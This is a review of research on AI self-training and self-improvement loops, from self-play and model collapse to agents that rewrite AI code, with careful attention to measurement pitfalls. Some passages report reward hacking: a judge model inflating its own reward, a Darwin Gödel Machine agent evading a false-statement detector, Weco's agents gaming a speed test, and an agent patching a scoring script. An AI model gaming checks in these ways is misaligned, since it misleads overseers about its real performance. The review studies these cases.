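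Most of this improvement occurred even without the trained judge. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator criticised itself during training, and to 31.2% when the trained judge did so. The trained judge made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it. Both versions relied on correct answers for the reward, so neither shows that a model can replace an answer key with its own judgment. The researchers suggest that a stronger generator could produce harder attempts for training the next judge, but they completed only one round of this process.

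In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) removed correct answers from the reward. Their model judges an answer against a list of written criteria, answering yes or no for each, and explains its decisions. A copy of the model grades the explanation, and that grade is the reward. The copy receives the new weights after every training step, so the two models improve or get worse together.

In the first design, the checker also answered yes or no. The model learned to say yes more often in both roles, and its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at 73%. Liu and colleagues then had the checker give a score from 0 to 4 instead. Reward and accuracy then rose together, with accuracy going from 72% to 79% over the same stretch of training.

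To decide when to stop, the researchers regularly tested the judge and its checker on 100 prompts with human-verified answers, which they never used in the reward. They combined the judge's accuracy with the checker's, counting the checker's twice, and kept the version with the highest combined score. For Qwen3.5-9B, that version came from about step 130 of 200.

| Test | Start | Best version | End of training |
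|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified prompts used to choose when to stop | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full set of criteria on similar prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

The largest gain, 12.9 points, was on the prompts used to decide when to stop training. The last three rows are better held-out tests, with gains of 1.6 to 3.4 points. Further training raised accuracy on the first test but lowered it on all the others, so a team that watched only the first test would have kept training.

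*RecurSE* also comes closer than the earlier loops to testing recursive improvement. Accuracy on the human-verified prompts peaked at 62.7% when the checker kept its original weights and 73.7% when it received each update, so improvements to the model seem to have helped it improve further. But a larger, fixed checker with 27 billion weights did almost as well on those prompts, at 73.1%, and better on two of three held-out tests, though much worse on medical answers. Updating the checker may therefore have helped mainly because the original one was weak.

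Finally, the team used the trained judge to choose preference pairs for a 27-billion-weight model. Training on these pairs raised its scores on three other tests by 0.6, 1.6 and 2.4 points. Pairs chosen by the untrained judge lowered the first score by 1.9 points and barely changed the other two. The better judge produced a better generator, but Liu and colleagues did not use that generator to start another round.

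## Models trained on problems and text they made themselves

In most of the loops so far, the model being trained answered questions from people or from a separate, fixed model. Once it has learned all it can from them, someone has to supply harder ones. A model that also writes its own problems could in principle keep improving without that help, and this approach worked very well in board games.

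### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with random weights and had the rules but no human games to learn from. Its training repeated four steps:

1. A neural network looks at the position and estimates how promising each move is and how the game will end.
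2. A search uses these estimates to explore many continuations, which usually gives a better choice of move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules score it as a win, draw or loss.
4. Training brings the network's first guess closer to the search's choice, and its forecast closer to the actual result.

The last step is a form of distillation, because the network learns to produce immediately what the search found slowly. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to copy. The loop is therefore partly recursive, although the search method, the training method and the rules never change.

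AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

New games required only computing power, the opponent was always at the right level, and the rules determined every result. Language tasks rarely have all three advantages. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such tasks often lack both a well-defined environment and a reliable automatic check.

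### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

In self-play for language models, a challenger writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. Both roles usually start from the same model, according to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which compares several such methods.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a single model to write problems and solve them, and chose problems whose answers a computer can check. Each problem is built around a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver is given part of this and must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

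The challenger proposes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different outputs when run twice. The solver then makes several attempts, and the challenger's reward depends on how often they succeed:

- If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate.

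A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore scores 0.75. The aim is to keep problems hard but still solvable as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on standard coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The model gained 5.0 points in coding and 15.2 in maths, although it had practised only on Python problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion.

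Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6. But Absolute Zero started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the other model started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored about 46.8. Self-made problems were a good substitute for 57,000 human-written ones here, but not clearly better.

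"Zero data" also refers only to this stage of training, since the original model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The main results compare scores before and after the entire stage, so they do not show whether each round helped the next.

### R-Zero: a vote supplies the answers

Most problems can't be checked by running a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without such a program by treating the majority vote among the model's own answers as the correct answer. Earlier systems had done this with problems that people wrote, but in R-Zero the model also writes the problems.

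R-Zero begins with two copies of a model. For each maths question that the challenger writes, the solver gives ten answers, and the most common one becomes the label, the answer that the system treats as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, then

challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition

Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten agree. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven answers agreed. The table shows the average score on seven maths tests.

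| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

For both Qwen models, more than three-quarters of the total gain came in the first round. Qwen3-4B gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second, and 0.6 in the third. Its score fell to 46.5 in a fourth round.

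The questions got harder over the rounds, and their labels became less accurate. The solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of those from round 3. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were correct in round 1, 69% in round 2 and 63% in round 3. A separate check against Gemini gave lower figures, falling from 71% to 42% over four rounds.

The reward formula makes this decline likely because it favours questions that split the solver's answers, and a vote is least reliable on those questions. Absolute Zero avoids this trade-off because Python's output is correct however hard the solver finds the problem.

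Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles. The model's score peaked after the first round and then fell. By round 3, only 33% of its labels were right. They suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets its answers from outside the model.

Wrong labels may not fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to get worse after round 1, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving when only about half of its labels were right. The researchers suspect that training the models only on material they made themselves also made their outputs less varied, but they did not test this.

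### Filtering the problems or correcting the reward

Developers can try to stabilise such a loop by filtering out faulty problems or by rewarding correct answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested these measures separately on a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted the output of Python programs. Their filter accepted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the model either for giving the correct output or for agreeing with its other answers.

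They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the artificial-language task. The table shows its accuracy after training.

| Solver's reward | Python, with filter | Python, no filter | Artificial language, with filter | Artificial language, no filter |
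|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 71% | under 1% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement with itself | 67% | under 1% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

The model learned under either reward with the filter, but neither reward worked on the Python task without it. Many of the unfiltered programs had no single right answer, for example because their output depended on a random ordering, so the solver learned little even from a reward based on the true output. When rewarded for agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time, much like the earlier model that answered "0" to everything.

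This second kind of collapse happened faster when the challenger had access to true outputs. The challenger then produced clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's answers to these converged more easily on the same wrong answer.

At least in this setting, the filter is therefore more important than the correct reward. The filter was enough by itself, while the correct reward was enough only where the language already ruled out ambiguous problems. The filter is also an external check, because it runs the program. R-Zero has no equivalent, because agreement among the solver's answers does not show that a question makes sense.

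Pu and colleagues then let some of the rejected problems through, while rewarding agreement. Letting in 5% of them lowered test accuracy only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. An average that included easier and less closely related tests still looked normal at 40%, so a team that watched only the average could have missed the collapse.

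In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the rejected problems. Accuracy later fell to 42%, compared with 67% when the filter stayed strict. Letting in the same share from the start had done little harm, so results may vary a lot between runs.

### Running out of useful problems

Even the stable runs stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the challenger's proposals entered the training pool. In one run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored ones, and levelled off after about 440 steps. Loosening the filter did not help, mainly because few proposals were valid problems at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

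The usual precautions against repetition are limited. In Absolute Zero, the challenger's prompt includes a few past problems and an instruction to write something different. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but only within the same batch, so the challenger can repeat an idea in the next batch. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists the effect of the starting examples on the variety of later problems as an open research question.

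### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

A higher score after self-training can reflect a new ability or only the sharpening described earlier. Testing the model once per problem can't distinguish the two, but testing it many times per problem can help.

For example, suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 40% of the time but B only 0.5% of the time. Its average success on one attempt rises from 6% to about 20%. With 64 attempts at each problem, though, it would almost certainly solve A both before and after training, while its chance of solving B at least once would fall from 73% to 27%, so it would solve fewer problems on average.

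Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran this test with a 4-billion-parameter model. For each task, the model saw two examples of a text edit, such as shortening a first name to an initial, and wrote a small program to make that edit. An exact checker ran the program on further examples. In each of two rounds, the model trained only on its programs that passed. The table shows the share of 200 easy and 200 hard tasks that it solved at least once.

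| Attempts per task | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 38.0% | 22.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the original with one or eight attempts but worse with 64. This reversal appeared in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks.

Strozzi calls this amplification. Gains counted as compounding in this study only if they grew from round to round, or if the trained model could solve more tasks with eight attempts than the original could with 64. Neither happened. Averaged over the four runs, the eight-attempt score rose by 7.2 points and then 1.9 on the easy tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on the hard ones.

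The checker made no mistakes in this experiment, so faulty judging does not explain the result. But the checker can approve only programs that the model writes, and nothing in the training rewarded exploration. The experiment ran only two rounds with one small model, so it can't rule out compounding gains in other settings. Strozzi cites ProRL, a study of much longer reinforcement learning, which reported success on problems that the original model failed at every attempt.

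### Comparing self-training with an outside teacher

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared self-training with training on solutions from a stronger model. They tested an 8-billion-weight model on 60 competition maths problems. For 22 of these, the original model had found the right answer at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the stronger model's solutions clearly raised the success rate on 8 to 11 of the 22, depending on the run. Three forms of self-training raised it on none, one or two.

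On the ten problems the original model had never solved, the teacher's advantage was too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment therefore shows that outside solutions helped with problems that model rarely solved, but leaves open whether they created wholly new abilities.

Such tests can easily mislead. Xu and colleagues also ran the untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second run, it solved 7 of the 25 problems that it had failed completely in the first, but it got each of them right only once, by luck. Counting a single success as a new ability would therefore make an unchanged model appear to have improved.

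On a larger set of 1,163 problems, however, one form of self-training caused some real losses. It raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but made the model unreliable on 106 problems that it had usually solved before. Repeated tests of an unchanged model typically showed about eight such losses.

### Model collapse

The loss of rare answers is related to model collapse, in which models get worse over generations as each one trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied it in several kinds of model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one wrote, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

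Rare material disappears first. If a fact occurs once in 10,000 sentences, a sample of 10,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact cannot learn it, and neither can its successors. Errors also accumulate, because each model's training data includes its predecessor's mistakes.

The simplest case is a bell curve. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new curve to those samples, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted curve's centre is the average of the samples, and its variance is the samples' average squared distance from that centre. The samples always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true centre, so with *n* samples

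expected variance of new curve = (1 − 1/*n*) × variance of old curve

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

A typical run does worse than this average, because a few runs stay wide and pull the average up. Half of all runs end below about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance keeps the average constant, but half the runs still end below about 36%.

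The effect is greatest at the edges. In the original curve, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre doesn't move, only about 0.1% of values lie that far out. In a language model, the equivalent of these outlying values would be unusual facts, styles and solutions.

### Keeping real data

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards everything except its predecessor's output. Developers don't have to do that, and a small change makes a large difference:

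| Samples used for each new curve | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 from the previous curve | 37% |
| 90 from the previous curve and 10 new real ones | 95% |
| All samples so far, including the original 100 | 98% |

In the last row, the variance lost per generation shrinks because each new batch is a smaller part of the total data. The expected variance falls by 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. Over infinitely many generations, the total loss is only about 1.6%.

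Experiments with trained models show the same pattern. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive generations of language models on children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but not when the researchers added it to the original stories and all the earlier generated text. They found similar results for models that generate images and molecular structures.

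Human data also helped R-Zero. Averaged over the ten tests in one comparison, a model trained on human-labelled problems scored 45.0, one trained on R-Zero's problems scored 44.3, and one trained on both scored 45.7. These differences are small, and the comparison did not test whether human data would have prevented the drop in round 4.

### Filtering with an external check

A filter can also bring in outside information through the examples it rejects. *G-Zero* (2026) calls robust filtering essential because repeated, unrestricted training on generated data risks model collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated data for two tasks, calculating properties of matrices and summarising news. Performance fell when they used the data unfiltered, but selecting examples with a checker prevented the decline, even when the checker was imperfect.

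In Pu's experiments, a strict filter stopped the loop from collapsing, even with a poor reward. In Strozzi's, a checker kept every wrong program out of the training data, yet the model still lost some of its rare correct solutions. A filter can remove mistakes, but restoring a good answer that the model has stopped producing requires another source, such as real data that contains it.

### How much outside information is enough

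Nobody knows how little outside information a self-training loop needs. In the bell-curve example, one new real sample in every hundred would hold the expected variance at about 66% of its original value in the long run, though the centre would still drift. A language model can lose much more than the width of one curve, so we can infer little from this figure about how much human text it would need.

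The loops in this section also received different kinds of outside information, which makes them hard to compare. AlphaZero had only the rules, which determined the result of every game. Absolute Zero had one trivial example, a Python interpreter and everything its model had already learned from human text. Pu's Python experiments started with 32 problems and eventually ran short of new ones. The SPICE system bases its problems on a collection of documents, so it still depends on text that people wrote. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training* concludes that fully self-driven improvement in language models remains an open direction.

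A direct test would run the same loop for many rounds with different amounts of human-written material, and measure success both on a single attempt and over many attempts. None of the self-play studies described here did this.

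## Agents that rewrite the code of AI systems

People wrote the code that ran each round of the self-training loops, and that code stayed the same while the model's weights changed. An agent that can program can also change code. Much of what an AI system can do depends on its code, such as the script that trains a model or the harness that turns a model into an agent, and a computer can run each new version and measure the result.

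Three systems from 2025 and 2026 let agents rewrite more and more code. Autoresearch lets an agent edit a small model's training script. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents edit their own code. In AIDE², one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent that does AI research.

### Autoresearch: an agent edits a training script

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch in March 2026. It repeats four steps:

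1. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model.
2. The script trains the model for five minutes.
3. A program measures the validation loss, which is the model's error in predicting text that it did not train on.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 overnight. Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions. The loss measure and time limit were fixed. Because of the time limit, an edit can't lower the loss just by training the model for longer.

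Karpathy ran the loop for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his small chatbot project. The agent found about 20 edits that lowered the loss. At full speed, the loop can run nearly 600 experiments in two days, so perhaps one in 30 helped. All of the edits also improved a 24-layer model that the loop had never used, which suggests that few of them were lucky results or worked only on the small model.

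None of this made the agent better at finding improvements, because it runs on a separate language model and nothing it found changed that model or its harness. The improvements would help the agent only if they were used in training its own model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has taken a small step of that kind by speeding up part of the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that edit themselves

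The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a more practical version, which the company developed with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It replaces the proof with a test. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), breaks the loop into five steps:

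1. The system keeps an archive of different versions of a coding agent.
2. It picks one version, which reads its own source code and the logs of its failures.
3. That version proposes a change and rewrites its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new version works, it joins the archive, and the system can pick it later.

The archive also keeps low-scoring versions, because changes to them sometimes lead to high-scoring ones. A system that kept only its current best version could get stuck with a design that scores well but is hard to improve.

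The agents could change their tools, instructions and working methods, but not the weights of the underlying language model, the benchmarks or the rules of the archive. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and better ways of handling long texts. They also started writing several solutions and comparing them, which is a form of best-of-N.

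These scores come from the same benchmarks that guided the search, not from held-out tests. However, agents selected on Python tasks also did better in other programming languages, so at least part of the gain was general.

The researchers also tested whether the agents became better at making improvements. In a control run, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%. Of the 30 points gained in the full run, 11 therefore seem to have depended on improved agents making the later changes. This is the most direct evidence of recursive improvement among the three systems. But the comparison covers only the final scores, so it doesn't show whether the gains grew from round to round.

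The design assumes that a better programming agent is also better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a programming task. However, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper, reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. It proposes judging an agent by its descendants' scores instead.

### AIDE²: one agent rewrites another

The startup Weco sells an agent that improves code by trying many versions of it. In July 2026, the company announced that it had run this agent on the code of a simpler, related agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives a full account.

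AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve. It writes new versions until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then submits the one it considers best. The tasks include training models, devising methods for difficult planning puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent studies earlier versions of the research agent and rewrites its code. The new version attempts all the tasks, and

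grade = average score of its submitted solutions on hidden data

If the grade beats the best so far, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

The research agent sees only a public score for each task, but whether its own code is kept depends on a hidden score. A version that exploits the public score therefore gains nothing unless its solutions also work on the hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so a higher hidden score has to come from a better method.

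The outer agent, the language models, the tasks, the budgets and the selection rule stayed fixed throughout the run. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agent used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and seven of them raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which people had worked on for two years, had a grade of 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

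The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with gaps of 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps between them. The last 14 steps brought no improvement. Progress did not speed up, and there was little reason to expect it to, because the agent making the rewrites never changed.

### Results on unseen tasks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested two of the improved versions, from steps 47 and 85, on four benchmarks not used in the run. Both versions beat the starting agent on all four, and version 85 also matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on each. Version 85 did best on programming contests and a set of research codebases, but the earlier version, 47, did best on training models and weather forecasting.

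The most surprising result was in weather forecasting, because the run had included nothing like it. Each agent tried three times to improve a physics-based forecasting program. Both improved versions found nearly the same solution every time, while the starting agent and the commercial agent each came close to it at most once.

Some of the changes in version 85 are easy to understand. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. Version 85 divides its effort among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues it in a different style.

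Version 85 also reads a summary of its past attempts instead of the whole history. This makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same money can buy more attempts.

Other changes did little or nothing. Version 85 has a rule to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well only by luck, but the researchers replayed the held-out runs and found that the rule had never changed a choice. They could not tell which parts of the new code mattered and which were leftovers from earlier steps.

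The scoring script for one task marked every test case as failed if a single case failed, and version 85 included a patch that prevented this. The researchers point out that the patch fixed the fault rather than exploiting it. But it also shows that the research agent's code could affect the scoring, and some of the rise in the agent's grade may have come from the repair.

Agents in these loops sometimes raised their scores without real gains. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's goal was to reduce false statements, an agent sometimes evaded the detector instead. Weco measured the problem in code for graphics chips by checking whether speed-ups in an isolated test carried over to real training programs. The starting agent gamed the test in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and version 85 in 12 (32%). The commercial agent did so in 39%. Selection on hidden scores probably helped lower the rate, but Srikanth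 and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused the drop.

### Weco's levels and the ignition test

Weco grades self-improvement on a four-level scale. The descriptions below are based on 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, and the two names come from *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post by the software company Noqta about the July announcement.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster by hand |
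| 1, "Net Positive" | Self-improvement is a better use of resources than human research and development |
| 2, "Ignition" | The improved agent is itself a better improver |
| 3 | Progress keeps speeding up on the same budget |

Weco claims only Level 1. According to Noqta, the company requires a sustained series of improvements that carry over to new tasks and beat a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. The held-out results support most of this. The comparison between eight days and two years is less clear because the outer agent was Weco's own commercial agent, so the eight-day run used those two years of work.

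To test for Level 2, Srikanth and colleagues promoted version 47 to the outer loop and had it rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. For comparison, the commercial agent rewrote another copy of version 47 for 50 steps. Each agent did this three times.

The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the commercial agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the commercial agent. That speedup could matter a great deal, but results varied so much between runs that three runs of each agent were too few to confirm it. The researchers call the test inconclusive and say that more runs would be too expensive. Weco said in July that it was "not near an intelligence explosion".

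Version 47 descends from the simple starting agent, not from Weco's commercial one, but the test did not also use the starting agent to drive the outer loop. That comparison could have shown whether the rewrites had made the agent better at making improvements, even if it was still no better than Weco's product.

Despite its title, the AIDE² paper therefore does not show that the system is recursive by Wu and colleagues' definition, which requires gains to strengthen the capacity for later gains. AIDE² improved an agent's ability to do research. Since rewriting agents is a kind of research, the improved agent could plausibly also be better at improving agents, but the experiment was too small to detect this.

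The grades may also have been approaching a limit, since the original run and both sides of the ignition test ended at about 0.78. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) says that self-improving systems usually get better and then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its developers measure improvement.

### Selection by luck

Scores on a limited test vary by chance, so the highest score among several versions of an agent usually overstates that version's ability. Suppose 20 versions can each solve half of all possible tasks. On a test with 16 tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, although it is no better than the rest. With 256 tasks, it will score about 56%. Chance variation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so using 16 times as many tasks cuts the overstatement to about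 a quarter, from 23 points to 6.

Measurement noise can make a harmful change look like an improvement even when only a single candidate is tested. Suppose a change lowers an agent's true score by 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the apparent gain will average 2.6 points. A loop that keeps such changes can record repeated gains while the system gets worse.

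In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in October with language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model saw some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The loop kept the best new version if it beat the current one on a selection test, and reused that test in the next round. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out questions.

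The researchers wrote down their main predictions before starting the runs. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests, and school maths. When the selection test had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In the banking task with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

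A larger test sometimes led to better instructions and more accurate scores. A model with 1.5 billion weights gained 13.7 points on a question-sorting task when it used 16 questions to select instructions, and 24.2 points when it used 256. The larger test made no clear difference in maths.

The effect matters more once a system is already good, because fewer changes improve it. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, instructions it had already improved in an earlier run. The table shows the average change over four further runs.

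| Task | Selection questions | Gain the loop reported | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Sorting questions | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Bank requests | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Bank requests | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

In the earlier exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the version they would have replaced. A mediocre version can also survive because of a lucky score. If its true accuracy is 60% but it scored 75% on the selection test, a better new version may fail to beat 75%. Hu and Tang saw signs of this but could not establish how many real improvements were rejected as a result.

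Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't help over whole runs. One rule picked the version that scored best on half the selection questions, then accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Runs with this rule ended 1.6 points below the simple loop on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a standard significance test lowered scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points in the two experiments on sorting questions, because the test rejected too many real improvements.

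A separate check on the reported gain did help. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it used about a tenth of the resources of the loop's own testing. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

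Hu and Tang tested instructions rather than code. Agents that write code may score differently each time they attempt a task, which adds noise and could make the overstatement larger. In AIDE², the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 is in a selection score of this kind, since the loop reused the grade to judge 99 rewrites. The results on the four unseen benchmarks are better evidence.

### Apparent gains in a model that never changed

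Chance can also produce apparent changes without any selection. In *Phantom Gains*, which compares self-training with training by an outside teacher, Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model the same tests as the trained ones, so anything it appeared to learn or forget had to be a measurement error.

When given one attempt at each of 200 maths problems, the unchanged model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between two runs. The researchers had set it to always choose its most likely next word, which should give the same answer twice, but the servers process several requests together, and this slightly alters the arithmetic. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by its success rate over 128 attempts removed nearly all the false changes.

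Counting a single success as a new ability also produced seven false gains, which were problems the untrained model solved by luck. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, but Xu and colleagues had first tested this stricter rule on the same data that suggested it, which made it look better than it was. When they checked all 110 comparisons they could make between runs of the untrained model, 5.8% of previously unsolved problems still passed the stricter rule.

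They solved this by combining 11 separate runs of the untrained model, for 1,408 attempts per problem, and testing each trained model's success rate against that baseline. They found no false gains when they checked the baseline on further runs of the untrained model. They recommend measuring the false-gain rate for every statistic, which needs no new experiments if a study has already tested the starting model several times.

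A single training run can also mislead. With one method, the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, so one run would suggest a net gain and another a net loss.

### Rules for accepting a change

A loop can also lose a particular ability while its average improves. An agent might get better at most tasks but start to misuse one tool, and the gains elsewhere would hide the loss. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, worked out what different acceptance rules can guarantee against this. Under their rule, a loop accepts a change only if

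- the average score rises by at least a set margin, and
- the score in every category is at least an anchor minus a tolerance.

The anchor is the level that each category has to stay near. Many loops use the current version as the anchor, and the losses can then add up. With a tolerance of 2 points, ten changes in a row can each take 2 points from the same category, and it ends 20 points down although every change passed. If the anchor is the original version, the total loss in any category can never exceed

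tolerance + 2 × largest estimation error

however many changes the loop accepts. If the anchor is the best level reached so far, the same limit applies to losses from that level. The margin protects the average. If it is larger than the measurement error, every accepted change is a real improvement on average. All of these guarantees hold with high probability, whatever system proposes the changes.

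They also require test data that the proposer has not seen. The loop can either draw new test items for each decision or reuse a hidden set and show the proposer only whether its change was accepted. The second method needs fewer test items, but the developers must replace the set after a certain number of accepted changes.

The main cost is data. If *N* is the total number of test items for one decision and *δ* is the chance of being wrong, the error in the measured gain is at most

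√(2 × ln(2/*δ*) ÷ *N*)

A loop needs about 4,200 items per decision to keep the error below 5 points with 99% probability. With 16 items, the formula allows an error of 81 points, so no realistic margin would be enough. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but common practice is far from guaranteeing a small error.

Strict acceptance rules let fewer changes through, and a loop stops improving when no proposed change can pass. The rules can block harmful changes but don't generate better ones, which is consistent with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter acceptance did not raise the final results.

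Hamm and Zhang also tried the rules with smaller samples, for which the guarantees no longer strictly hold. A language model edited prompts for several kinds of reasoning task. Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point while the average rose. Testing only the final prompt would have missed the loss in all 13. With the original or best level as the anchor, none of the 30 runs lost a category.

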